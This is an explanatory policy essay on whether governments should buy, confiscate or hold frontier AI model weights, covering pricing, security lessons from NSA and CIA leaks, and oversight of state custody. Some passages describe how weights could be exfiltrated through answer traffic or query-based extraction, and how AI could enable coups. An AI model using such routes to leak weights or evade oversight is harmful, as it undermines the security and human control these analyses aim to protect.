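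China's Data Security Law defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which covers a weights file, and companies must cooperate when officials request data under it. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 adds a general duty to support intelligence work. A Chinese developer that refused would be far less likely than Anthropic to find a court willing to set the order aside. These laws mainly let the government obtain a copy of the weights. Outside a mobilisation, they contain little that would force the company to give up its own copy, and Beijing has little need to do that while it can tell the company what to do with the weights.

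## What would it cost, and would paying create more sellers?

Model weights need a price whether a government buys them or takes them under a law that requires compensation. The buyers of Russian uranium could refer to the market price that power stations paid for fuel. Frontier weights have no such market, because developers sell access to their models and keep the weights.

### Four possible prices

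A government could pay what the model cost to train, what the seller would lose by giving it up, what the whole company is worth, or the value of the harm the purchase should prevent. For Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, the first three amounts range from a few billion dollars to more than a trillion.

Anthropic doesn't publish the cost of training each model. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026. That money paid for more than one model, so training a single one probably cost much less. Anthropic would resist a price based only on the cost of training one model, because revenue from its successful models also has to cover researchers and failed experiments.

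Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate it takes in about $23 billion in four months, the recent average time before an open-weight model catches up. A buyer could subtract little from this for costs Anthropic would avoid by losing its main product, because the company owes $69.8 billion within twelve months under its purchase and lease commitments, also about $23 billion every four months. The $23 billion in revenue is a ceiling on what Anthropic would lose, since some customers would use its older models instead. Accounting profit would be a poor measure because the company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so giving up the model would appear to cost it nothing.

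The company's value is far higher and much less stable, and it has twice shifted with no change in the weights. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it had promised but not yet issued. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a first-day close of just over $97, which added nearly $190 billion to the lower figure. A few weeks earlier, some investors had cut their estimate from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

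The fourth price depends on how likely a theft is and how much damage the thief would do. If a purchase lowered the chance of theft by 2.8 percentage points, as in the invented example of the developer and the vault, and a theft would cost the public $1 trillion, the purchase would be worth $28 billion. Well-informed officials could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about the $1 trillion estimate.

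Inflection, the start-up whose staff and models Microsoft acquired in March 2024, shows the same spread on a smaller scale. The company said it trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100 chips, using about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, training took about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million to $28 million at rental prices of $2 to $4 per chip-hour. Investors reportedly valued the company at $4 billion in 2023, although its chatbot was free and earned almost nothing.

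| Method | Anthropic, late 2026 | Inflection, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | Undisclosed, probably a few billion dollars at most | $14–28 million, without staff or failed experiments |
| Income lost | Up to $23 billion over four months | Almost nothing |
| Value of the company | $1.1–1.5 trillion at the offer price | $4 billion the year before |
| Harm avoided | $28 billion, if a theft would cost $1 trillion | Probably close to zero |

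Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, far more than the training cost but far less than the developer's earlier value. Part of the payment was for the staff, so it is weak evidence of what the weights alone would have sold for.

Small developers can be expensive to compensate, and some may have models too dangerous to ignore. A start-up might have spent $20 million on a specialised biology model and have no customers, yet securing that model could prevent as much harm as securing Anthropic's best model. A government would get its best bargain from a company like this, provided that the company had no other serious bidder.

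### Why the price falls within months

A new model earns more than its rivals because customers can't get the same quality elsewhere. Once another company offers an equally good model, the two compete on price, and once such a model is free to download, anyone with enough chips can sell access for little more than the cost of running it. Large customers who pay for use can then switch quickly, without waiting for a subscription to expire. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* describes most of Anthropic's revenue as payment for use, and says five customers provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026.

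Suppose a new model earns its developer $2 billion a month more than it would if anyone could download an equally capable model, and this premium shrinks steadily to nothing over four months. On the day of release, the remaining premium is worth $4 billion. Two months later it is worth $1 billion, because both the time left and the monthly premium have halved. A price that seemed fair at release could therefore be four times too high after two months of negotiation. The contract could set a price that falls every week until the seller delivers the weights and deletes its copies, which would also give the seller a reason to hurry.

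Companies keep some of the premium for longer than this simple account suggests. Customers build their software around one developer's tools, and some buy from a supplier they trust even when a cheaper model scores as well. A successful company can also become more valuable while each of its models loses value. Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, as it replaced one model with the next. Its shareholders are paying mostly for models that don't exist yet, and a government that wanted only the current model would have no reason to pay for future ones.

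### When would a purchase pay for itself?

A purchase breaks even when its price equals the expected harm it prevents. In the example, paying $10 billion reduces the risk of theft by 2.8 percentage points, so the purchase is worth making only if a theft would cause more than about $357 billion of damage on average ($10 billion divided by 0.028).

The table varies the price and the time left before an equivalent model becomes public. It uses the same invented risk figures, so a purchase reduces the chance of theft more when that time is longer.

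| Price | One month left (0.7 points) | Four months (2.8 points) | Seven months (4.8 points) | Twelve months (8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $143 billion | $36 billion | $21 billion | $12.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $1.4 trillion | $357 billion | $208 billion | $125 billion |
| $100 billion | $14.3 trillion | $3.6 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

These are average losses per theft, and many thefts might do little harm. If only one in ten led to a disaster, each disaster would have to cause about $3.6 trillion in damage to justify paying $10 billion for a four-month lead. The buyer should also count only the damage a thief does before equivalent weights become public, since afterwards anyone could do the same damage.

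For comparison, the White House put the worldwide damage from NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, at about $10 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion. A theft would therefore have to cause as much damage as 36 NotPetyas, or carry about a one in 45 chance of a pandemic as costly as COVID-19. A model that mainly helps criminals break into companies is unlikely to meet that test. A model that could help someone start a pandemic might, but only if it meaningfully increased the thief's ability to do so.

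On the same terms, buying the whole of Anthropic for $1.5 trillion would break even only if a theft caused at least $54 trillion in losses, which is more than the American economy produces in a year. That comparison is a little unfair, because the government would also get a business it could run or resell. Buying Kazakhstan's uranium looks far better. Under the invented risks, the purchase cut the chance of theft over ten years by 47 percentage points, so the estimated $27 million price would break even at a loss of $57 million, and a single bomb could do thousands of times that much damage.

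Whether a purchase is worth its price also depends on the best alternative. In the example, an exclusive purchase lowers the four-month risk of theft by one percentage point more than custody in place does. If custody in place cost $1 billion and the purchase cost $10 billion, the extra $9 billion would pay for itself only if a theft cost more than $900 billion.

The price is a transfer, since the seller's owners gain what taxpayers lose, but the public also loses the use of any model that the government takes off the market. For a popular model, that loss could exceed the price, because customers usually get more out of a product than they pay for it.

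### A known buyer attracts sellers

A government that pays according to the harm avoided rewards developers for increasing the risk. Suppose a developer lets its security slip until its yearly chance of theft rises from 10 to 20 percent. The exclusive purchase then reduces the risk of theft over four months by 6.5 percentage points instead of 2.8. At a loss of $357 billion per theft, the government's break-even price rises from $10 billion to about $23 billion, and the developer saves money on security. Making the model more dangerous would also raise the price.

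Something similar happened in carbon markets. United Nations rules let factories earn credits by destroying waste gases that warm the climate, including HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that plants in Russia had produced unprecedented amounts of waste gas once they could earn more credits for destroying it. This was profitable because the credits were worth much more than the extra gas cost to make.

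Frontier models are expensive to make, which gives the government some protection against developers building them just to sell. Anthropic earns $10 billion in less than two months, so it probably wouldn't redirect its research to win a government payment of that size. A struggling developer might, and it could train an existing open-weight model further on hacking or biology for a small fraction of the cost of a new model. If the government bought the result, other companies could repeat the process with the same open-weight model.

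Some companies would exaggerate what their models could do, just as many offers of Soviet fissile material were bluffs. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) notes that many people already suspect developers of using apocalyptic forecasts to inflate their value before selling shares. A buyer could expose crude exaggeration by testing the model, as the British and American AI institutes already do, but would find it harder to judge whether a thief could use a high-scoring model to make a weapon.

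Threats would be harder to handle than bluffs. A company with few customers loses little by publishing its weights, so it can credibly threaten to do so unless the government pays. It could make the threat implicitly, with a press release announcing an open-weight launch next month. The company could then accept payment, train a slightly better model and announce another launch.

### Could the terms of purchase prevent this?

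Keeping the price secret, as the United States did with the Kazakh uranium, could stop it from becoming the minimum that later sellers demand, but it wouldn't hide that there was a buyer. The CIA's standing offer for Stingers probably helped raise their price even though the agency announced nothing. Secrecy also makes it harder for legislators to notice that officials have overpaid. Secrecy seems worthwhile only for an unannounced model.

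A government could instead promise to buy only once. The purchase of Kazakhstan's uranium didn't depend on such a promise, because Kazakhstan couldn't enrich more. An AI developer, however, can train another model, giving the government the same reason to buy again. It would help to pay only for models whose training began before officials announced the scheme, but the government might abandon that rule when an especially dangerous model came up for sale. Australia was able to make a one-off purchase of about 650,000 guns in 1996 and 1997 because it had also banned people from owning them. A one-off purchase of weights would need a similar ban or licensing rule for comparable models, which might make most later purchases unnecessary.

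Tying payment to security standards would discourage neglect of security more directly. The government could pay only developers that had met an agreed standard for a year, and release part of the money after inspectors had searched for forgotten copies. This would probably work for rich companies, which have the staff to comply, but it would exclude the weakly secured holders whose weights are easiest to steal. The government could still buy from them but pay less, for example only the cost of training, so that a company that had neglected security would not profit from the danger it had created.

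Unlike payment, liability for weak security makes a careless company poorer. A court could order a developer to pay for the harm a thief did with its weights, but the victims would have to prove which model the thief had used and that better security would have prevented the theft. They might not even know that a theft had occurred. The damages could also be more than the company has. Anthropic's $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments would cover little more than a third of a $357 billion loss, and a much smaller loss would bankrupt a small developer. The Atomic Energy Commission had already learned from the losses at Apollo that financial liability wasn't enough.

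Fines for failing an inspection don't require the regulator to wait for a theft or measure the harm. The most useful combination of terms seems to be a price based on training cost, a cut-off date and fines for poor security. These terms would still leave the threat of publication. The government can remove that threat only by making it illegal to publish the most dangerous weights, which raises free-speech questions that American courts haven't settled.

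### Shares in AI companies

The largest proposals of 2026 for public ownership of AI would have given the government shares in the developers rather than model weights. Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI businesses, which include data centres, chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Each company would have to issue the Treasury enough new shares to give it 50 percent of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, halving the existing owners' stake.

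A seven-member commission would hold the shares, vote them and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. Those directors could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit without fear of a lawsuit. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days. Each year, Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this spending would start at more than $1,000 a person.

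Sanders defends the tax by arguing that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, often without the writers' permission. His office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. That is misleading, because the government would lose as much as all the other shareholders combined, even though it would have paid nothing for its shares. The money for the payments is also uncertain. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund couldn't sell its shares and would depend on dividends, which Sanders admitted many AI companies aren't profitable enough to pay. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

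The Trump administration discussed taking voluntary stakes in AI companies. *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* (NOTUS) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025 and that Anthropic was not in such talks. According to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller 2026, Semafor), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government-backed investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. They hadn't decided by June, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had been unenthusiastic about government stakes. *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia* (Sen) reported that in October Trump said he might consider deals with OpenAI and Anthropic but ruled out nationalising the leading companies.

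Buying the shares would be expensive. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The same stake in Anthropic would have cost about $109 billion at its offer price.

A stake of this kind would not give the government the weights, because the company would still own them. Shareholders can vote for directors and receive dividends, but they can't take a portion of the weights, and the board and managers decide who has access to them. The Sanders bill doesn't mention weights or their custody.

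Enough votes could give the government indirect control. Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes, so nobody could overrule them by buying ordinary shares on the stock market. Sanders's bill would take half of every class of share. With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority, but it would need allies to pass its own proposals. Its directors could argue for better security or for custody in place, and might well succeed, but the company would still own the weights.

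A "golden share", which carries a veto over particular decisions, would suit nonproliferation better than a large stake. The government already has one in US Steel that covers decisions such as moving production abroad. With a similar share in an AI developer, the government could require its permission for selling, publishing or moving the weights without owning half the company, though this would not prevent theft.

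A large stake could make the government less careful. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that the government would gain from the company's growth. Half of Anthropic at the offer price would be worth about $550 billion. If officials withdrew a dangerous model and the shares fell by a tenth, the fund would lose $55 billion and the public's annual payment would shrink. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that a government with such a stake might be less willing to impose or enforce safety rules. The commission's legal duty to consider public safety partly addresses this concern, but voters would notice a smaller payment sooner than they would notice that a theft had been prevented.

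### Taking the weights without paying market value

Ackerman would pay nothing. After readers took his earlier call for nationalisation as a plan for a bailout, he wrote in November that the owners of AI companies "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He treats control of AI as a question of sovereignty, and thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to take control.

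The best argument for confiscation, which he doesn't make, is that it removes the reward for creating danger. If the government never paid for weights, nobody would build a hacking model or dismiss the guards in the hope of being paid. The break-even calculation would also no longer include a purchase price, only the cost of guarding the weights and the value of the model to its users.

In the United States, the Defense Production Act no longer allows even paid requisition, and the plan would conflict with the constitutional duty to compensate owners. Sanders tries to avoid that duty in his bill by calling the transfer a tax. The Congressional Research Service warns in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill as unconstitutional. Other democracies have similar limits. In January 1982, France's Constitutional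 Council rejected a law nationalising banks and industrial groups, partly because the compensation was too low, and parliament had to pass a more generous one.

Even where the law allowed confiscation, fear of it could cause the spread that the government was trying to prevent, unless the government acted without warning and secured every site at once. An AI developer that expected confiscation could copy its weights to another country or publish them within hours, whereas a uranium plant couldn't duplicate its stock overnight. The developer could also train its next model abroad or conceal a dangerous ability. The government would need the company's engineers to find every copy and keep the model running, and they would have little reason to help.

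Paying less than market value might keep some of the deterrent while provoking less resistance. The government could cover the documented cost of training and the wages of the people who helped with the transfer, but not expected profits. American courts generally set compensation at market value, so these terms would be easier to write into a voluntary contract or licence conditions than to impose afterwards. Officials also couldn't count on banning a model's sale to reduce what they owed, because courts usually disregard a fall in value that the government caused by planning the acquisition. If regulators had banned the sale for genuine safety reasons before anyone proposed taking the weights, the developer would already have lost most of its market, and training cost might be the most it could get.

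## Would weights be safer with the government, and what would it do with them?

A government that bought a model's weights would have to guard them and decide what to do with them. In the invented example of the developer and the vault, thieves had a 10 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 2 percent chance of stealing them from the vault. American agencies have lost enough copyable secrets to make the 2 percent figure doubtful, although a government can protect a file in some ways that no company can.

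### What a state can do that a company can't

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the attackers that RAND's highest security level is meant to stop. They are espionage organisations with more than 1,000 people, who can attack a company's network, recruit its staff and tamper with its hardware in a single operation lasting years. The company sees only the parts of the operation that reach its own systems, but an intelligence agency may be reading the attackers' messages and could warn it that a particular engineer is a target.

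Governments also have legal powers that companies lack. They can search a suspect's home with a warrant and prosecute people who reveal classified information. American law bars most private employers from giving their staff lie-detector tests, but exempts the government. This last advantage is limited because the tests can miss spies, as they did when the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two while spying for Moscow.

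Agencies already run buildings designed to protect secrets, with thick walls, armed guards and computers cut off from outside networks. Staff can't bring in phones or even fitness trackers. Finding AI engineers to work there would be harder. A background check can take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, so many of the best candidates might never get through. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that leading engineers would sooner join a start-up than move to a remote site in North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on weight security, replied that most work in a lab doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would cover only a small group.

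*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most alarming claims about company security. Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If that is true, the labs need much better protection, but buying today's weights would accomplish little because China would already have them. Most of the sources are anonymous, and nobody has publicly confirmed the thefts.

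A government can provide much of its expertise without possessing the weights. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest giving developers more access to the government's personnel vetting, intelligence and penetration testing, in which friendly hackers look for ways in. They expect a purely voluntary scheme to improve security only in places. If the government took custody of the weights but left them at the developer's site, it could require the developer to accept the same help. Moving the weights to a government site would mainly add the security of the site itself, and would separate the model from the rest of the company's business.

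### The tools the NSA and the CIA lost

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that security researchers traced to the NSA. The following April it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows and could take over a computer without the user clicking on anything. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years before it warned Microsoft, which issued a fix a month before the release. Many organisations hadn't installed the fix by May, when the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers. The attack led English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the United States and Britain blamed North Korea for it. In June Russia's military used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack that the White House later estimated had caused about $10 billion in damage.

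Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, but investigators found that two insiders had taken NSA material home. Harold Martin, a contractor, had accumulated as much as 50 terabytes over about twenty years, and Nghia Pho, an NSA developer, kept classified files on a home computer. Prosecutors charged neither man with supplying the group.

The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that Chinese hackers had used versions of some of the tools a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, and suggested that the hackers might have captured them during an NSA attack. Weights are safer in this respect, because an agency can attack a foreign network with code that a model has written without sending the model to the target.

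The CIA's loss of its hacking tools is a closer match. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them under the name Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer, had copied the documents the year before, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes. The agency's internal review, part of which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes, which is well within that range. The review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, and the reviewers thought that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known.

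The NSA and CIA both had cleared staff, guards and strong reasons to be careful. Others used the NSA's copyable weapon to do serious harm even after a fix existed, and no fix exists for leaked weights. The CIA's secret files leaked from a network where people used and modified them every day, as AI developers do with weights.

Neither case shows how often such losses happen. If two agencies each lost a major collection of tools once in ten years, the rate was 10 percent a year per agency, the same as the invented figure for the developer. Over twenty years, it would be 5 percent. This estimate is crude because the two agencies were chosen for having failed, and it leaves out agencies that lost nothing and any unnoticed losses. Still, it suggests that a government vault would need to work very differently from those offices to justify the 2 percent figure.

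The NSA tightened its rules after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer afterwards, told AI Frontiers that the agency began treating trusted insiders as a real threat. It monitored staff for unusual behaviour and required two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks. But Martin kept taking files home until his arrest in 2016, and in 2023 Jack Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group.

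Hackers, whom officials linked to China, have also breached the vetting system. In 2015 the US government disclosed that they had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The records listed debts, relatives and foreign contacts, which would help a spy decide whom to approach.

Guards can fail too. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, the Tennessee site that had taken in Kazakhstan's uranium. They reached the outer wall of the building where the site stores highly enriched uranium. Cameras were broken, and guards had grown used to false alarms. The activists didn't get inside, and a thief who did would still have had to carry the heavy metal out.

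### A vault and a working model

A model that nobody uses is fairly easy to protect. The government could encrypt the weights, store them on drives in safes at two guarded sites, and leave the drives disconnected. Staff would need to check now and then that the drives still worked and copy the weights to new ones. Since only a few people would visit, a few times a year, guards could search them all and film everything they did.

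Running the model requires far more equipment. The operator has to decrypt the weights and load them into the memory of AI chips, about sixteen H100s for each running copy of a model with a trillion weights. These draw about 11 kilowatts, and a data centre with 10,000 H100s needs 7 megawatts for the chips alone. Hardware fails often at that scale. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, mostly because of hardware faults. Software dealt with nearly all of them, but somebody still has to replace failed parts, and a replacement could contain a hidden device. Harris and Harris warn that important data-centre components come from China and that moving their production would take years.

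Engineers also have to update the software and investigate faults. If they work inside the guarded zone, more people can reach the decrypted weights. If they connect from outside, an attacker can try to use the same connection.

Customers also need a connection, and an attacker who had broken in could use it to send out the weights disguised as answers. Suppose each running copy produces 2,000 tokens a second for all its users together, at four bytes per token. A data centre with 600 copies then sends out 4.8 megabytes a second, enough to carry a one-terabyte file in about two and a half days. An attacker who used only 1 percent of that traffic would need about eight months. A single copy that served a few government analysts would send out 8 kilobytes a second, and the theft would take four years even if the attacker used all of it. A physical limit on outgoing data could therefore protect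 a small government service without hindering it. The limit would protect a popular commercial model much less, because serving its customers requires such a large outgoing connection.

A model's answers to ordinary queries reveal something about its weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used such queries to recover one complete layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That is far from a whole model, and OpenAI changed its service in response. But Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody can extract its weights. Cryptographers, by contrast, have worked on the equivalent problem for decades and know that a computer can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it.

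RAND's 2024 report recommends keeping weights on a few closely controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring outsiders to test the defences by attacking them. It also recommends confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. For the highest level of security, it calls for new hardware that would answer queries but never release the weights, much as banks' security devices use a key without revealing it. For research that needs closer access to the weights, it suggests completely isolated networks.

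A government that took custody of a model in public use would therefore have to run a large, hardened AI data centre. Few agencies have one, and most of the people who know how to run one work for developers and cloud companies. Custody in place would rely on those companies' data centres and staff. A government that insisted on its own data centre would probably hire many of the same engineers as contractors, the way the NSA hired Martin.

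### Delete it, store it or use it

The United States planned to dilute Kazakhstan's uranium into reactor fuel, so that nobody could make a bomb from it without an enrichment plant. No equally good method exists for weights. The closest is unlearning, which is further training to remove particular knowledge from a model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained such models on some of the removed facts, and accuracy on the other removed facts returned to about 88 percent of its original level. Retraining a model is also far cheaper than building an enrichment plant. Unlearning also leaves the original file intact unless somebody deletes it, whereas dilution uses up the weapons-grade uranium.

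| Choice | What the government could still do | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing, unless it trained the model again | None from the deleted copies |
| Store offline | Study the model or restart it later | Low, but it lasts as long as the file |
| Use for defence | Find and repair flaws in its own and others' systems | Higher, because the model is running |
| Use for intelligence or war | Break into foreign networks, analyse intercepted messages, plan operations | Higher, and rivals have more reason to steal it |

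Deletion reduces proliferation most and costs almost nothing. Officials would still find it hard to choose, because they might want the model later to investigate an attack or to test defences against a similar model. Governments have been similarly reluctant to destroy smallpox, which is also dangerous and easy to copy. In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended destroying the last official stocks by June 1999, but the United States and Russia kept theirs for research, and the assembly has repeatedly postponed the date. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s in a storeroom near Washington. Scientists have since built a related virus from DNA ordered by post, so destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone. Deleting a model would likewise not eliminate the risk if somebody else could train an equivalent.

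Storing the weights offline keeps the capability available to the state, but the storage may not need to last long. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, there is little left to protect, and the government could delete the weights or return them to the developer. The contract could require officials to check every few months whether such a model is available, so that the government doesn't keep guarding weights that no longer need it.

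Defensive use has the clearest public benefit, since the government could use the model to look for weaknesses in hospitals, power grids and its own networks. But an attacker could exploit the same flaws. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying, and the NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for years. With a powerful model, agencies would face that decision far more often. A purchase agreement could require them to report every flaw to the software maker by default, and to get approval from outside the agency before keeping one secret.

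Using the model for intelligence or war would change the purpose of the purchase. The United States already had far more bomb material than Kazakhstan, so the 1994 deal gave it no new military power, but a government that bought an exceptional hacking model might gain an ability it had lacked. The model could be stolen from fewer places, but the government would have more reasons to use it than the company did. Rival states might also speed up their own programmes in response, which would spread the capability the purchase was supposed to contain.

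### Should the state have this much power?

Some people would object to government custody even if the weights were perfectly secure. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone trying to seize power has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. AI systems that did their work would remove that obstacle. Exclusive government control would increase the danger, because courts, journalists and opposition parties would have no comparable AI. Even Harris and Harris, who want the United States to prepare for a national project, say that traditional checks and balances weren't designed for an AI far more capable than humans.

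A government with its own copy and the right to modify it could also ignore a refusal like the one Anthropic gave the Pentagon.

People who trust elected governments more than companies answer that leaving the weights with the developer concentrates power too. Anthropic's seven founders control a majority of its votes, and citizens can't vote them out. A government faces elections and courts, and it is bound by constitutional limits that don't apply to companies. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a constitutional government with long-established checks was a safer place for such power than an AI start-up and its chief executive.

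This is a good argument about what governments do in public, but government custody of weights would be mostly secret. In 2006 a secret American court began approving the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The courts and Congress stopped the programme only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, broke the law to reveal it to the public in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. The argument for trusting the government is much weaker still in a country without fair elections or independent courts.

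The power a government gains from holding weights also depends on which models others have. If several companies sell equally capable models, one more copy in a government data centre adds little to that power. The danger is greatest when the government holds the only copy of a model well ahead of the rest, which is also when an exclusive purchase would do most to prevent proliferation. The safeguards would therefore have to be in place before the purchase.

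### Split keys, logs and inspectors

A government could encrypt the stored weights and divide the key among several people. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is 42. A computer picks a random number, say 7, and plots a line that starts at 42 and rises by 7 with each step. The first holder receives the line's height after one step (49), the second its height after two (56), and the third its height after three (63). Any two of them can work out the line's slope and follow it back to 42. One holder can't, because lines of every slope pass through a single point. Real keys have dozens of digits, and the arithmetic wraps around like a clock so that one share reveals nothing about the key. To require three holders instead of two, the computer uses a curve instead of a line.

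ICANN, which manages the internet's address system, protects its most important key in a similar way. It keeps the key at two guarded American sites and assigns seven trusted outsiders to each. At least three of the seven must attend before staff can use the key, and ICANN broadcasts each session online. For model weights, the key holders could come from the agency, the legislature, the courts and the developer.

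Splitting the decryption key among several holders controls who can unlock the weights, but not what happens afterwards. Once the weights are unlocked, whoever operates the computer could make an unencrypted copy and never need the holders again. If the model ran every day, the holders would be needed only when the system restarted.

Usage logs would help monitor a running model. The software can add to each entry a hash of the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the hashes that follow no longer match. An outside body that received the latest hash every day could detect any attempt to rewrite the record, but not the use of a second copy of the model that kept no log.

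Requiring approval from a court or legislature could limit what officials use a model for. Judges couldn't review each query, since a busy model answers thousands a minute, but they could approve an operation and its targets in advance. The court that oversees American intelligence surveillance rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its defenders point out that the government often changes an application before the court approves it, and that in one three-month period in 2013 the judges required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications. But the judges usually hear only from the government, so a court for AI operations should include a lawyer to argue against the government's applications.

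In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes stronger controls for a single government-run project to build human-level AI, but takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over decisions such as training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. A team separate from the project's managers would estimate the risk of catastrophe. Staff could raise concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to record and resolve each complaint. The project would also have plans for responding to theft of the weights and to an attempt by insiders to seize power. Most of these measures would also suit a custody agency, although a president who could dismiss board members might be able to circumvent them.

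Harris and Harris want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person could use such an AI system unchecked. The American chain of command is an odd model for that, because the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Its two-person rule stops a rogue officer from launching one. Copying these rules would protect the weights from junior staff but would not limit the president, who would have the most power over them.

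Inspectors from outside the agency would need their own computers and staff. When Senate investigators examined the CIA's interrogation programme, they worked on computers in a building that the CIA provided. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the investigators' files.

### Keeping weights with a third party

If neither the company nor its government seems trustworthy enough, an international body could hold the weights. The nearest working example is at Ulba, the plant that sold its uranium to the United States in 1994. Since October 2019, it has stored 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in a fuel bank for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement* describe the bank as a "supply of last resort" for countries that lose their normal source of reactor fuel. The IAEA owns and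 manages the uranium, while Kazakhstan is responsible for guarding it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which contributed $50 million. The bank is meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

A bank for AI models could divide the work in the same way. It could also offer supervised use of a strong model to countries that might otherwise train or steal one. But the fuel bank is fairly easy to guard because its uranium can't make a bomb without further enrichment. A bank of frontier weights would hold the dangerous item itself, and the host country could copy the weights without leaving a shortage for inspectors to find.

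In 2026, Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium, which is much closer to bomb material. Before American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten to twelve nuclear devices if enriched further, according to Antena 3's *Kazahstanul se oferă să depoziteze uraniul îmbogățit al Iranului*. President Tokayev told the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, in late May that Kazakhstan was willing to store the uranium if Washington and Tehran reached a deal, Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reported. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* named Ulba as the proposed site.

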